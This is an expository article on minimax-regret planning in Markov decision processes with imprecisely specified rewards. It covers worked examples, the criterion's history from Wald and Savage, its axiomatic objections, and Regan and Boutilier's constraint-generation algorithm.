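# Minimax regret for decision processes with imprecisely specified rewards

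## Decision processes with a set of possible rewards

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing what to do without knowing exactly how much each outcome is worth. The chooser starts with a set of possible ways to score outcomes, works out how far each course of action could fall short of the best available one under the same scoring, and picks the course of action whose largest shortfall is smallest. The rule comes from mid-twentieth-century statistics, where it applied to single decisions. Since 2009, researchers have also applied it to agents that take a series of actions, each of which changes the situation the agent faces next. The two main alternatives there are maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, and averaging over a probability distribution.

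### Policies, returns and occupancy frequencies

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has finite sets of states and actions. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and p₀(s) is the chance of starting in state s. The agent earns a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, possibly at random, and its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards the agent earns by following it.

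One way to compute a return is to count visits. Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. These numbers are the policy's occupancy frequencies. Multiplying each one by its reward and adding up gives the return:

return = Σ f(s, a) r(s, a) = r·f

The frequencies must satisfy a bookkeeping condition, since an agent cannot be in a state without having started there or arrived there. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, derives it for every state s′:

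Σₐ f(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) f(s, a)

The left side counts discounted visits to s′. The right side adds the chance of starting in s′ to the discounted inflow from every state, including s′ itself. Summing the equation over all states shows that the frequencies always total 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

A small example from the same notes illustrates this. From a start state, one action leads to a good state and another to a bad state, both of which lead back to the start. Only the good state gives a reward, of one unit per visit. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always chooses the good state has a discounted visit count of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26, for the start and about 4.74 for the good state. The counts sum to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ) as expected, and the return is about 4.74.

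Conversely, any non-negative f that satisfies the condition corresponds to some policy, which can be recovered by dividing f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s. The set F of all such f is a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies. If an agent tosses a coin at the outset to choose which of two policies to follow, its frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, so they also lie in F. A single policy that randomizes in each state therefore earns the same return under every reward function. For this reason the literature uses "policy" and "occupancy frequencies" almost interchangeably.

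### Why the rewards form a set

An analyst can estimate transition probabilities from records of past transitions, but rewards express what a particular person wants. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the idea that an agent can simply observe rewards "a convenient fiction" and give three reasons why rewards are hard to state. First, people find it extremely difficult to turn a sense of better and worse into precise numbers, as decision analysts have long known. Second, an MDP needs a reward for every state and action, and even their small problem of dividing three units of computing resource between two servers has 900 state-action pairs. Third, people confuse immediate reward with long-term value. In the three-state example, the start state has a reward of zero but an expected long-term value of 4.74, compared with 5.26 for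 the good state, so someone asked how good the start state is could well score it almost as high as the good one.

One approach is to work with all the reward functions that remain possible instead of requiring a single one. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) defines an imprecise-reward MDP (IRMDP) as an MDP in which a feasible reward set R replaces the reward function r. Each member of R is a reward hypothesis. Everything else, including the transition probabilities, stays fixed and known.

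R can take several forms. The simplest is a finite list, as when three experts each propose a reward function and it is unclear which is right. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) work with lists of whole MDPs, which may also differ in their transitions. Another form gives each reward a lower and an upper bound, so that R is a box with one dimension for each state-action pair. The most general form in common use is a polytope, the set of all r that satisfy a system of linear inequalities Cr ≤ d. A polytope can constrain rewards relative to one another, for instance by requiring that the reward for a server not decrease when it has more resource. Such inequalities may come from an expert's prior bounds, a user's answers to questions, or observed behaviour that is assumed to be rational.

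The regret of a fixed policy is a convex function of r, so its maximum over a polytope occurs at a corner. A list can therefore be expanded into a polytope, by adding every weighted average of its members, without changing any policy's max regret. But a box for ten states and five actions has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a thousand trillion, which suggests why computation is hard.

A further assumption is that the agent does not see its rewards as it acts, so it cannot learn which hypothesis is true. Grand-Clément shows the effect of this assumption in an example with a single state and two actions, where either the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. An agent that cannot see rewards does best in the worst case by choosing at random with equal odds, for a return of 5 when γ is 0.9. If the agent could see the reward from its first action, it could stay or switch accordingly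 and get a return of 9.5. This advantage disappears if R also contains the weighted averages of the two hypotheses, because under one of them both actions give ½ and seeing the rewards does not help.

### The criteria

Maximin ranks policies by their worst return. Its optimal value is

MMN(R) = max over f in F of [ min over r in R of r·f ]

Averaging requires a probability distribution over R. Because the return is linear in the rewards, the expected return of f is r̄·f, where r̄ is the mean reward function. The planner can therefore solve one ordinary MDP with rewards r̄ and ignore the rest of the distribution. This makes averaging the easiest of the three rules to apply if someone can supply the probabilities.

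Minimax regret takes three steps. The regret of a policy f under a hypothesis r is what the best policy for r would have earned beyond f:

Regret(f, r) = max over g in F of [ r·g − r·f ]

The max regret of f is its largest regret over the feasible set, and minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any policy can achieve:

MR(f, R) = max over r in R of Regret(f, r)

MMR(R) = min over f in F of MR(f, R)

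The same name serves for the rule of choosing a policy that achieves this minimum. Regan and Boutilier describe the definition as a game. A decision maker commits to f, and then an imaginary adversary chooses both a reward function and a rival policy g so as to make f look as bad as possible. If g is held fixed and only r varies, the adversary's best result is the pairwise max regret,

PMR(f, g, R) = max over r in R of [ r·g − r·f ]

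which is the most by which g can beat f. The max regret of f is then the largest of these numbers over all g.

All three rules use the same returns r·f, but regret subtracts them from a benchmark, the optimal return under each hypothesis. If the benchmark is the same for every hypothesis, as in the one-state example, regret is a constant minus return, so minimax regret coincides with maximin. Minimizing average regret is always equivalent to maximizing average return, because the average benchmark doesn't depend on the planner's choice. Using regret instead of return can therefore change that choice only when the planner optimizes for the worst case and the optimal return differs between hypotheses.

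### Three policies and two hypotheses

A simple example has one state, three actions (Safe, A and B) and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so always choosing the same action has a return of ten times its reward. Under hypothesis 1, the rewards for Safe, A and B are 0.5, 1.2 and 0. Under hypothesis 2, they are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6. The best achievable return is therefore 12 under hypothesis 1 and 6 under hypothesis 2. A policy's regret under each hypothesis is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return.

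| Policy | Return, hyp. 1 | Return, hyp. 2 | Worst return | Regret, hyp. 1 | Regret, hyp. 2 | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| A | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| A with probability 6/11, Safe with 5/11 | 8.82 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.18 |

A maximin planner picks Safe, whose worst return is 5. No mixture of the three options has a higher worst return. With a weight of ¼ on hypothesis 1 and ¾ on hypothesis 2, the weighted returns are 5 for Safe, 3.75 for A and 4.5 for B. A mixture's weighted return therefore cannot exceed 5, so no mixture can earn more than 5 under both hypotheses.

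A planner restricted to deterministic policies minimizes max regret by picking A, with a max regret of 5. Mixing does help here. If the planner plays A with probability p and Safe otherwise, the regret is 7(1 − p) under hypothesis 1 and 1 + 4p under hypothesis 2. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so max regret is lowest when they are equal, at p = 6/11, where both are 35/11, or about 3.18. No policy does better, because with weights of 4/11 on hypothesis 1 and 7/11 on hypothesis 2, Safe and A each have a weighted regret of 35/11 and B has one of 48/11.

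Allowing randomized policies lowers the minimax regret in this example from 5 to 3.18. Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, mainly so that their algorithm has a finite number to search. They concede that randomized policies may do better on some problems, but deterministic policies had very little regret on their benchmarks. Another reason to avoid randomized policies is that, as Grand-Clément remarks, they leave part of the decision to a random number generator, which is awkward to explain to a doctor or a patient.

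An averaging planner picks B if the probability of hypothesis 1 is below 1/6, Safe if it is between 1/6 and 4/11, and A if it is above 4/11. At a probability of 1/10, B has the highest expected return, 5.4, but if hypothesis 1 is true, B earns nothing when 12 was available. The maximin choice, Safe, earns 7 less than the best available return in that case. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, make the general point that optimising either a worst-case or an average objective can lead to a policy far below the optimum under some model.

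Writers often commend minimax regret as the less conservative of the two worst-case rules. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020), for example, presents it as a way to find robust policies that are not overly conservative. In this section's example, however, the regret-minimizing mixture has a worst-case return of 31/11, about 2.82, while Safe guarantees 5. Someone who needs a return of at least 4 should therefore choose Safe, whatever its regret.

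### Adding a constant to one hypothesis

Adding 1 to every reward under hypothesis 2, while leaving hypothesis 1 unchanged, raises every return under hypothesis 2 by 10. The returns become (5, 15) for Safe, (12, 11) for A and (0, 16) for B. The worst returns are now 5, 11 and 0, so a maximin planner restricted to deterministic policies switches from Safe to A. (With mixing allowed, the new maximin choice is A with probability 10/11 and Safe with probability 1/11.) The regrets do not change, because the optimal return under hypothesis 2 also rises by 10.

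This matters because the constant is often arbitrary. Grand-Clément notes that shifting all the rewards of a single MDP by the same amount leaves its optimal policies unchanged, so someone who infers rewards from optimal behaviour cannot recover the constant. An expert who scores states from 0 to 10 and another who scores them from −5 to 5 may have the same preferences, but a maximin planner who puts both experts' hypotheses into R lets their choice of zero point influence the policy. I would not call that a fault of maximin when the zero point is meaningful, as it is for money or years of life, but the zero point is usually arbitrary for rewards that people construct from vague preferences. By contrast, multiplying one hypothesis's rewards by a positive number does change regret. For example, halving the returns under hypothesis 1 cuts Safe's regrets to (3.5, 1) and makes it the best deterministic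 choice.

### A different regret in online learning

Reinforcement learning has another quantity called regret, and the two are easy to confuse. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and that learns over K episodes. In each episode k the agent follows some policy πₖ, and the regret is the running total of what it loses while learning:

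Regret(K) = Σₖ [ optimal value − value of πₖ ]

Each term resembles the regret of an IRMDP, but the sum grows with experience, and the aim is to make it grow slowly. Azar and colleagues prove a bound that, for long enough runs, grows with the square root of the total number of steps, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In that literature, "minimax regret" means the smallest total regret that any learning algorithm can guarantee over a class of models, and the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) writes it as a function of the number of rounds T. An IRMDP has no rounds, so its regret is a single number. The planner fixes a policy in advance and the agent learns nothing about the rewards by acting, so an agent that ran the mixture above repeatedly would lose 3.18 in expectation every time.

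### What a max regret of δ guarantees

If a policy f has max regret δ, then, as Regan and Boutilier put it, "no policy will outperform f by more than δ", whichever hypothesis in R is true. Learning the exact rewards could therefore raise the return by at most δ, so a planner who can tolerate that loss doesn't need to ask more questions. When δ is zero, f is optimal under every hypothesis, even if individual rewards are still uncertain.

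A planner can also fix δ first and then look for policies that stay within it. Song and Marrero do this for the treatment of high blood pressure, with a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or roughly eleven days in full health. In their models, future blood pressure and cholesterol are uncertain, and a doctor may choose any treatment from a recommended set at each visit. Among about 32 million adults with more than one admissible treatment, they could certify alternatives within the limit for 93.6%. This limit is much easier to judge than a δ of 0.03 on a made-up reward scale, because its unit has a meaning.

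The guarantee does not indicate how high the return will be. Subtracting 100 from every return under hypothesis 2 in the example leaves the mixture's max regret at 3.18 but lowers its worst return to about −97.

The guarantee also applies only to expected loss. An agent that tosses the coin and draws Safe then follows a policy that loses 7 under hypothesis 1, and even a deterministic policy can do worse than expected in a single run. Similarly, δ bounds the loss averaged over p₀, so the loss from a state where the process begins with probability one in ten could be as large as 10δ. Song and Marrero avoid this by setting a separate limit for each state.

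The bound is guaranteed only for the reward hypotheses in R. If the true rewards gave B a return of 50 and the other two policies nothing, the mixture with a max regret of 3.18 would have a regret of 50.

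## Minimax regret before 2009

### Wald's worst-case rule

Abraham Wald brought worst-case reasoning into statistics in a 1939 paper that treated hypothesis testing as a choice between actions. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes the model he developed over the next decade. A statistician has to act without knowing which of several states of the world is true. The loss from an action depends on the state, and an experiment may provide evidence about it. The statistician therefore chooses a decision function, which assigns an action to each possible result of the experiment. The risk of a decision function in a given state is its expected loss in that state.

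If each state had a probability, the statistician could minimize the average risk. Wald thought that these probabilities often don't exist or are unknown, and for such cases he suggested the decision function whose largest risk is smallest. He later compared the problem to a two-person game in which Nature picks the state. He conceded that Nature doesn't want to harm the statistician, but thought it was perhaps not unreasonable to act as if it did. Wald measured risk by the loss itself rather than by the shortfall from the best action, so his rule is maximin with the sign reversed.

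His support for the rule was lukewarm. He called it a reasonable solution when no probabilities are available, and used it largely as a mathematical tool. He showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax solution also minimizes average risk for some probability distribution over the states. This is true in the three-policy example, where Safe, the maximin choice, also has the highest average return when hypothesis 1 has a probability of ¼.

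### Savage's version

In a 1951 review of Wald's book on decision functions, Leonard Savage stated the minimax rule in terms of loss, meaning the best income available in a state minus the income from the chosen act. If the acts are policies and the states are reward hypotheses, this loss is the regret of an IRMDP. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage avoids the word "regret" as too charged with emotion. The Swiss economist Jürg Niehans had published the same idea in German in *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen* (1948), so some writers call it the Savage–Niehans rule. Savage gave much of the credit to Wald, who considered it typical for the best available income to be zero in every state. In such problems loss equals negative income, so Savage's rule and Wald's agree.

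A ladder example shows why the difference matters elsewhere. The owner suspects that the ladder is defective. Replacing it yields −1 unit of utility whether or not it is defective. Using it yields −10 if it is defective and +1 if it is sound. A maximin chooser replaces it because the worst case is then −1 rather than −10. Suppose a free test gives the right verdict 95% of the time. Following the test yields an expected −1.45 if the ladder is defective, which is below −1, so the maximin chooser ignores the test and replaces the ladder. The same happens with any test that can pass a defective ladder. Savage found this so absurd that he called the income version "utterly untenable for statistics".

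Regret gives a different result. The best action earns −1 with a defective ladder and +1 with a sound one, so using a defective ladder has a regret of 9 and replacing a sound one has a regret of 2. Following the test has an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound. The test is worth using because its maximum regret is 0.45, compared with 2 for always replacing the ladder.

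### Savage's reservations

Regan and Boutilier describe minimax regret as a criterion that Savage "suggested (though not endorsed)", an accurate description of his 1954 book. One of the book's examples is an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Taking a losing bet and declining a winning one both have a regret of one stake. Minimizing max regret therefore means tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet, even though almost anyone in 1954 would have bet against obsolescence.

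Another example, which Savage credits to Herman Rubin, concerns estimating the probability p of heads from n tosses, with squared error as the loss. The usual estimate is the observed share of heads. The minimax estimate pulls that share slightly towards ½, which makes its expected loss the same for every p. With 100,000 tosses, the usual estimate's expected loss is at most 0.64% higher than the minimax estimate's, and it is higher only if p is within 0.04 of ½. At p = 0.8, the minimax estimate's expected loss is 55% higher than the usual estimate's. Few people would accept that increase for a tiny gain in the worst case, unless they believed that p was very close to ½.

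Savage was willing to use the minimax regret rule when the minimax regret is small compared with what one could lose by choosing other serious options. Someone with a broker's tip may argue for a different act, but cannot deny that the loss from the minimax act is at most a known, tolerable amount. Cheap observations often make that amount small.

Savage also offered a second reading, in which the members of a group must act together but assign different probabilities to the facts. Each member's loss is what that member thinks the group gives up by not following his or her advice. As Giocoli quotes the 1951 review, the aim is that "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible". This resembles the case of several experts who each propose a reward function, except that Savage's group shares one utility function. Savage named two drawbacks that also apply to the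 experts. The number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference, which he called "flagrantly undemocratic", and members can gain by misreporting their views.

He later lost confidence in the project. In 1961 he called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure", and in the preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded statistical devices of the day.

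### Options that nobody takes

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret can make the choice between two options depend on a third that nobody takes, and this objection has persisted. Minimax regret therefore violates the condition usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a policy C, with returns of −10 under hypothesis 1 and 9 under hypothesis 2, to the three-policy example shows the effect.

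| Policy | Returns | Regrets without C | Max | Regrets with C | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5, 5 | 7, 1 | 7 | 7, 4 | 7 |
| A | 12, 1 | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 8 | 8 |
| B | 0, 6 | 12, 0 | 12 | 12, 3 | 12 |
| C | −10, 9 | – | – | 22, 0 | 22 |

C raises the best achievable return under hypothesis 2 from 6 to 9, which adds 3 to every other policy's regret there. A's max regret rises from 5 to 8, while Safe's stays at 7 because its worst case is hypothesis 1. The best deterministic choice so switches from A to Safe, even though C has by far the largest max regret of the four policies. Randomizing makes the change smaller but doesn't remove it. The probability of A in the best mixture falls from 6/11 to 3/11, C gets no weight, and the minimax regret rises from 3.18 to 5.09.

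The reversal does not depend on exact values. Safe is the best deterministic choice if C returns between 8 and 17 under hypothesis 2, and B is the best if C returns between 17 and 28. Savage had already observed that such reversals typically occur over ranges of values, and *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) likewise calls the failure very widespread.

Neither of the other rules behaves this way. A maximin planner picks Safe with or without C. An averaging planner may switch to C if hypothesis 1 has probability below 4/19, but adding C never makes that planner switch from A to Safe.

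Adding a single action to an MDP can change which existing policy minimax regret recommends. In the example, C is a fourth action in the only state, with rewards of −1 and 0.9. An MDP with ten states and five actions in each has 5¹⁰ deterministic policies, and a sixth action in one state adds 5⁹ more, or nearly two million. Any of these may set a new benchmark under some reward hypothesis, even if the recommended policy never visits the state with the added action. An analyst should therefore delete forbidden actions before computing regret, since leaving them in can alter the choice among permitted ones.

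Savage compared the reversal to a customer who asks the butcher for duck instead of chicken on hearing that there is also goose. He agreed that a rule with this property cannot identify the best act, but replied that nobody had claimed it could. He described it as a rule of thumb for cases where the probabilities are too vague to define "best". He found the reversal natural for a group. A banquet committee about to order chicken might well compromise on duck once some members learn that goose is available.

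### What each rule gives up

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum that appeared in print in 1954, examines which formal conditions each such rule satisfies. Three of the conditions distinguish the rules discussed here. Minimax regret violates the first, that adding an option should not change the ranking of the existing options. Maximin violates the second, that adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis should not change the ranking. The third is that listing the same hypothesis twice should make no difference.

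Averaging with equal weights fails the last condition. In the original example, A averages 6.5 and Safe averages 5, but listing hypothesis 2 twice lowers A's average to 4.67, below Safe's. Both worst-case rules ignore duplicates, the feature Savage called undemocratic. An averaging planner can avoid the problem by splitting hypothesis 2's probability between the two copies, but it must then supply probabilities instead of treating all hypotheses alike.

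Later work added lotteries and a condition called independence, which requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when a chance of some third option is mixed into both. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) summarizes the classic results. Independence, together with standard conditions such as a complete ranking and continuity, characterizes expected utility. Maximin over a set of probability distributions keeps the complete ranking but satisfies independence only when the third option has the same return in every state.

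Suppose a planner must choose between Safe and A, but a coin toss will impose B half the time. Without the coin, the worst returns are 5 for Safe and 1 for A, so a maximin planner prefers Safe. With the coin, the returns become (2.5, 5.5) for Safe and (6, 3.5) for A, so the planner prefers A. Mixing B into every available option halves every regret, so the ranking by regret does not change.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought the axioms for minimax regret into one framework. *Maximin Safety* (2015) lists the main axioms of an earlier characterization by Stoye: independence in the menu form just described, a symmetry condition that rules out treating some states as more probable than others, and a restricted version of the condition that Chernoff had found violated. Under the restricted version, a new option may affect the ranking of the old ones only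 if it is strictly better than all of them in some state. C meets this requirement because its return of 9 under hypothesis 2 is higher than any other policy's. A policy with returns of (4, 5.5) would not, because it would leave both benchmarks unchanged. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) still uses this restricted condition, under the name "independence of never strictly optimal alternatives".

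Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) axiomatized a more general model that allows beliefs about likelihood. In one special case, the chooser has a set of probability distributions and minimizes the largest expected regret over the set. If the set contains every distribution, this is Savage's rule, and if it contains only one, it is expected utility, which has no menu dependence. Stoye uses this connection to define a chooser as perceiving ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities, when their choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

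These results show exactly where menu dependence comes from, but they give no reason to accept it. Anyone who thinks rational choice must follow a single ranking will still reject the rule, as *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision* does in calling it "a non-starter". The objection matters less to an engineer who has a fixed, carefully chosen set of actions and wants a bound on the loss more than a theory of rationality.

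### From unknown states to unknown utilities

Savage's decision maker knows the value of each outcome but is unsure of the facts. From about 2001, researchers building recommendation software applied regret to the opposite case, in which the program can predict the outcomes but does not know how much the user values them. Hyafil and Boutilier describe this use as recent in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012), which was first presented at a conference in 2004. The definitions are the same, except that a set of feasible utility functions replaces the set of states.

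The change creates a problem of scale, because each column is now a different utility function, and doubling one function doubles its regrets. Savage's tables avoid this by using one person's utility scale for every column. A common remedy is to fix the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 100 in every function. The question "Is this flat worth at least 65?" then means "Would you rather have this flat for certain than a lottery with a 65% chance of the best outcome and a 35% chance of the worst?" Decision analysts call this comparison a standard gamble.

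When utility is uncertain, a program can ask its user questions about it. Wang and Boutilier (2003) compared ways of choosing questions that would reduce minimax regret quickly. Boutilier, Patrascu, Poupart and Schuurmans (2006) extended the approach to products with many interacting features, where the program cannot list every configuration. They wrote utility as a sum of functions, each involving a few features and having upper and lower bounds, and used integer programming to find the minimax-regret configuration.

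An example with three flats shows how regret guides the questions. Suppose that flat X is worth between 40 and 90, Y between 55 and 70, and Z between 20 and 60, with each value varying independently. X has a max regret of 30, which occurs if it is worth 40 and Y is worth 70. The max regret of Y is 35 and that of Z is 70, so the program recommends X. Asking whether Z is worth at least 40 cannot reduce the minimax regret, whatever the answer, although Z's value is quite uncertain. Asking whether X is worth at least 65 is much more useful. If the answer is yes, the max regret of X falls to 5. If it is no, the program switches to Y, which then has a max regret of 10. In either case, the program can stop if the user accepts a possible loss of that size.

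All of this assumes that the user answers accurately. If X is really worth 40 and Y 70, but the user says yes by mistake, the program recommends X and reports a bound of 5, when the actual loss is 30. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) makes this criticism of the regret-based methods, which treat each answer as a hard constraint and cannot handle contradictory answers. A Bayesian program, which keeps a probability distribution over utility functions, can treat an answer as evidence that may be wrong, but it needs a prior and a model of the user's errors.

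### Maximin for MDPs with adversarial costs

None of these recommendation problems involved a sequence of actions. For MDPs, the closest precedent was *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* by McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in which an opponent picks the cost function after the planner has fixed a policy. Their running example was a robot that must cross an area where the opponent has placed sensors. With rewards as negative costs, the planner's problem is maximin. For a finite list of reward hypotheses r₁, …, rₘ, it is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently:

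maximize v, subject to f in F and rᵢ·f ≥ v for every i

Here v is the return that f guarantees. The opponent solves a matching linear program to find the mixture of hypotheses that minimizes the best policy's return. The two programs have the same optimal value, so each solution proves the other optimal. To avoid writing out a long list of cost functions in full, McMahan and colleagues start with a few policies and cost functions, solve that small game, add each side's best reply, and repeat until neither side can improve.

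Maximin is even easier to compute if R is a box. Occupancy frequencies are never negative, so every policy's worst case has all rewards at their lower bounds, and the planner can solve one ordinary MDP with those rewards. The upper bounds therefore have no effect. If A's reward in the three-policy example could be anything from 0.1 to 100, and Safe's were known to be 0.5, a maximin planner would still choose Safe.

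Other work on imprecise MDPs before 2009 also did not use regret. According to Regan and Boutilier, most of it used maximin, and its algorithms dealt mainly with uncertain transitions. Delage and Mannor considered uncertain rewards, but they used a percentile criterion, which requires a prior and ranks policies by the return they reach with a chosen probability. Zhang and Parkes learned about a student's rewards by changing them and watching how the student's behaviour changed, and also used maximin.

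The linear programs for maximin do not apply directly to regret. Once f is fixed, a maximin adversary chooses only r, so r·f is linear in the unknowns. A regret adversary also chooses the rival policy g, so the term r·g is a product of two unknowns. With a short list of hypotheses, a planner can avoid this product by solving one MDP per hypothesis to find the benchmarks. But a polytope contains infinitely many hypotheses and often has too many corners to list, and no published method could compute minimax regret for an MDP with rewards of that kind.

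## The first algorithm for imprecise rewards, 2009

Regan and Boutilier published such a method in 2009. It works for any feasible reward set that is a bounded polytope, defined by Cr ≤ d, and doesn't require listing the polytope's corners.

The 2009 algorithm could not use dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP, which breaks the problem into one decision per step. Unlike maximin, regret cannot be broken up this way, because the imaginary adversary could then pick new rewards at every step. Suppose one state has a reward somewhere between 0 and 1 and all other rewards are zero. Policy f visits that state once, at step 1, and a rival g visits it once, at step 2. With γ = 0.9, f earns 0.9 times the reward and g earns 0.81 times the reward, so g never beats f. But an adversary who could change the reward between steps would set it to 0 at step 1 and to 1 at step 2, and f would seem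 to have a regret of 0.81. The method therefore has to use the same reward function for the whole run.

### Generating constraints one at a time

Regan and Boutilier start by writing minimax regret as one minimization:

minimize δ, subject to f in F and r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every g in F and every r in R

The constraints force δ to be at least the max regret of f, so the smallest possible δ is the minimax regret. Each constraint is linear, because for a given g and r, r·g is a constant and r·f is linear in f. There are infinitely many constraints. We only need one for each corner of R, paired with the best policy for that corner, but R can have too many corners to list.

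Most of these constraints have no effect on the answer. In the three-policy example, two of them determine the solution. Regan and Boutilier therefore use Benders' decomposition, a technique from 1962 that splits a large optimization problem into two smaller ones and alternates between them. Here it amounts to adding constraints only when they turn out to matter:

1. Solve the master problem, which is the minimization above with only the constraints generated so far. This gives a policy f and a value δ.
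2. Solve the subproblem, which finds the reward function r and the rival policy g that make the regret of f as large as possible. Regan and Boutilier call this pair the witness.
3. If the max regret of f equals δ, stop. Otherwise, add the witness's constraint to the master problem and return to step 1.

The master problem is a linear program almost identical to the one for an ordinary MDP, so it is quick to solve. If the subproblem finds no constraint that f violates, f satisfies all the infinitely many constraints, including those not in the master problem.

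The procedure came from the earlier work on recommending products. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) applied it to a car-rental problem with about 62 billion configurations, each with its own constraint. It needed 63 of these constraints and took 15 seconds. For a house-buying problem with about 48 million configurations, it needed seven constraints. In the worst case, however, the procedure has to generate every constraint before it stops.

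### Upper and lower bounds

Each pass through the loop gives two bounds on the minimax regret. The master value δ is a lower bound, because the master problem limits the adversary to the witnesses found so far, and an adversary with fewer options can't cause more regret. The max regret of f is an upper bound, because the minimax regret is no larger than the max regret of any available policy.

The bounds therefore limit how much the planner can lose by stopping early. If the upper bound is 5 and the lower bound is 4, further computation can reduce the max regret by at most 1. Only better information about the rewards could bring it below 4.

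The lower bound never falls, because each pass only adds constraints to the master problem. The upper bound can rise from one pass to the next, so the planner should keep the best policy found so far instead of the latest one.

### Three iterations on the three-policy example

In the three-policy example, suppose R consists of the two hypotheses and all their weighted averages. The reward for Safe is then always 0.5, and as the reward for A rises from 0.1 to 1.2, the reward for B falls from 0.6 to 0. This R is a line segment, the simplest kind of polytope that contains more than one point.

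The master problem starts with no constraints from witnesses. Regret is never negative, so the lower bound is 0, and the planner can start with any policy. Suppose it starts with Safe. Solving the subproblem shows that Safe has its largest regret, 7, under hypothesis 1, where A earns 12 and Safe earns 5. This adds the constraint 12 − r₁·f ≤ δ to the master problem, where r₁ is the reward function of hypothesis 1.

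In the second iteration, the master problem has only this constraint. Always choosing A satisfies it with δ = 0, so the lower bound stays at 0. Solving the subproblem shows that A has a max regret of 5, which occurs under hypothesis 2, where B earns 6 and A earns 1. The new constraint is 6 − r₂·f ≤ δ.

With both constraints in place, the solution to the master problem balances the two hypotheses. It is the mixture from earlier, A with probability 6/11 and Safe with probability 5/11, and its value is 3.18. Solving the subproblem yields no reward function in R under which the mixture loses more than 3.18, so the procedure stops.

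| Iteration | Policy | Lower bound | Worst hypothesis | Rival policy | Max regret of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 0 | 1 | A | 7 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 2 | B | 5 |
| 3 | A 6/11, Safe 5/11 | 3.18 | 1 and 2 equally | A or B | 3.18 |

A planner who can tolerate a loss of 5 could stop after the second iteration and use A. The starting policy affects the sequence of iterations but not the final result. If the planner starts with A, the first witness is hypothesis 2, and the master problem then returns B, whose max regret is 12. The upper bound rises from 5 to 12 before falling to 3.18.

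### Finding the worst reward function

The subproblem is the hard part because both r and g are unknown in the product r·g. Regan and Boutilier note that writing the subproblem directly in terms of occupancy frequencies gives a non-convex quadratic program, which may have many local optima.

One way to avoid the product is to fix a reward function and find the best rival policy for it, then fix that rival and find the reward function that most favours it over f, and so on. Each step is a linear program, but the process can stop before it finds the max regret. If f is Safe and the process starts from hypothesis 2, the best rival is B. Hypothesis 2 is also the reward function that most favours B over Safe, so the process stops at a regret of 1, although the max regret of Safe is 7.

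The exact method describes the rival policy by its values instead of its occupancy frequencies. Let V(s) be the return that the rival expects from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be its return if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual. A yes-or-no variable I(s, a) equals 1 if the rival takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The subproblem becomes

maximize Σ p₀(s) V(s) − r·f, subject to

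Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + (1 − I(s, a)) M(s, a)

Σₐ I(s, a) = 1, with every I(s, a) equal to 0 or 1

Cr ≤ d

where the first three constraints hold for every state and action, and M(s, a) is a large constant. Because f is fixed at this stage, r·f is linear in r, and no line multiplies one unknown by another. The result is a mixed-integer program, meaning a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

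The third constraint takes the place of the missing product. If the rival takes action a in state s, then I(s, a) = 1 and the constraint becomes V(s) ≤ Q(s, a). Together with the second constraint, this makes V(s) equal to the value of the chosen action and at least as high as the value of every other action, so V is the optimal value function for r. If the rival does not take action a, the term M(s, a) makes the constraint too loose to have any effect. Optimization researchers call this a big-M constraint.

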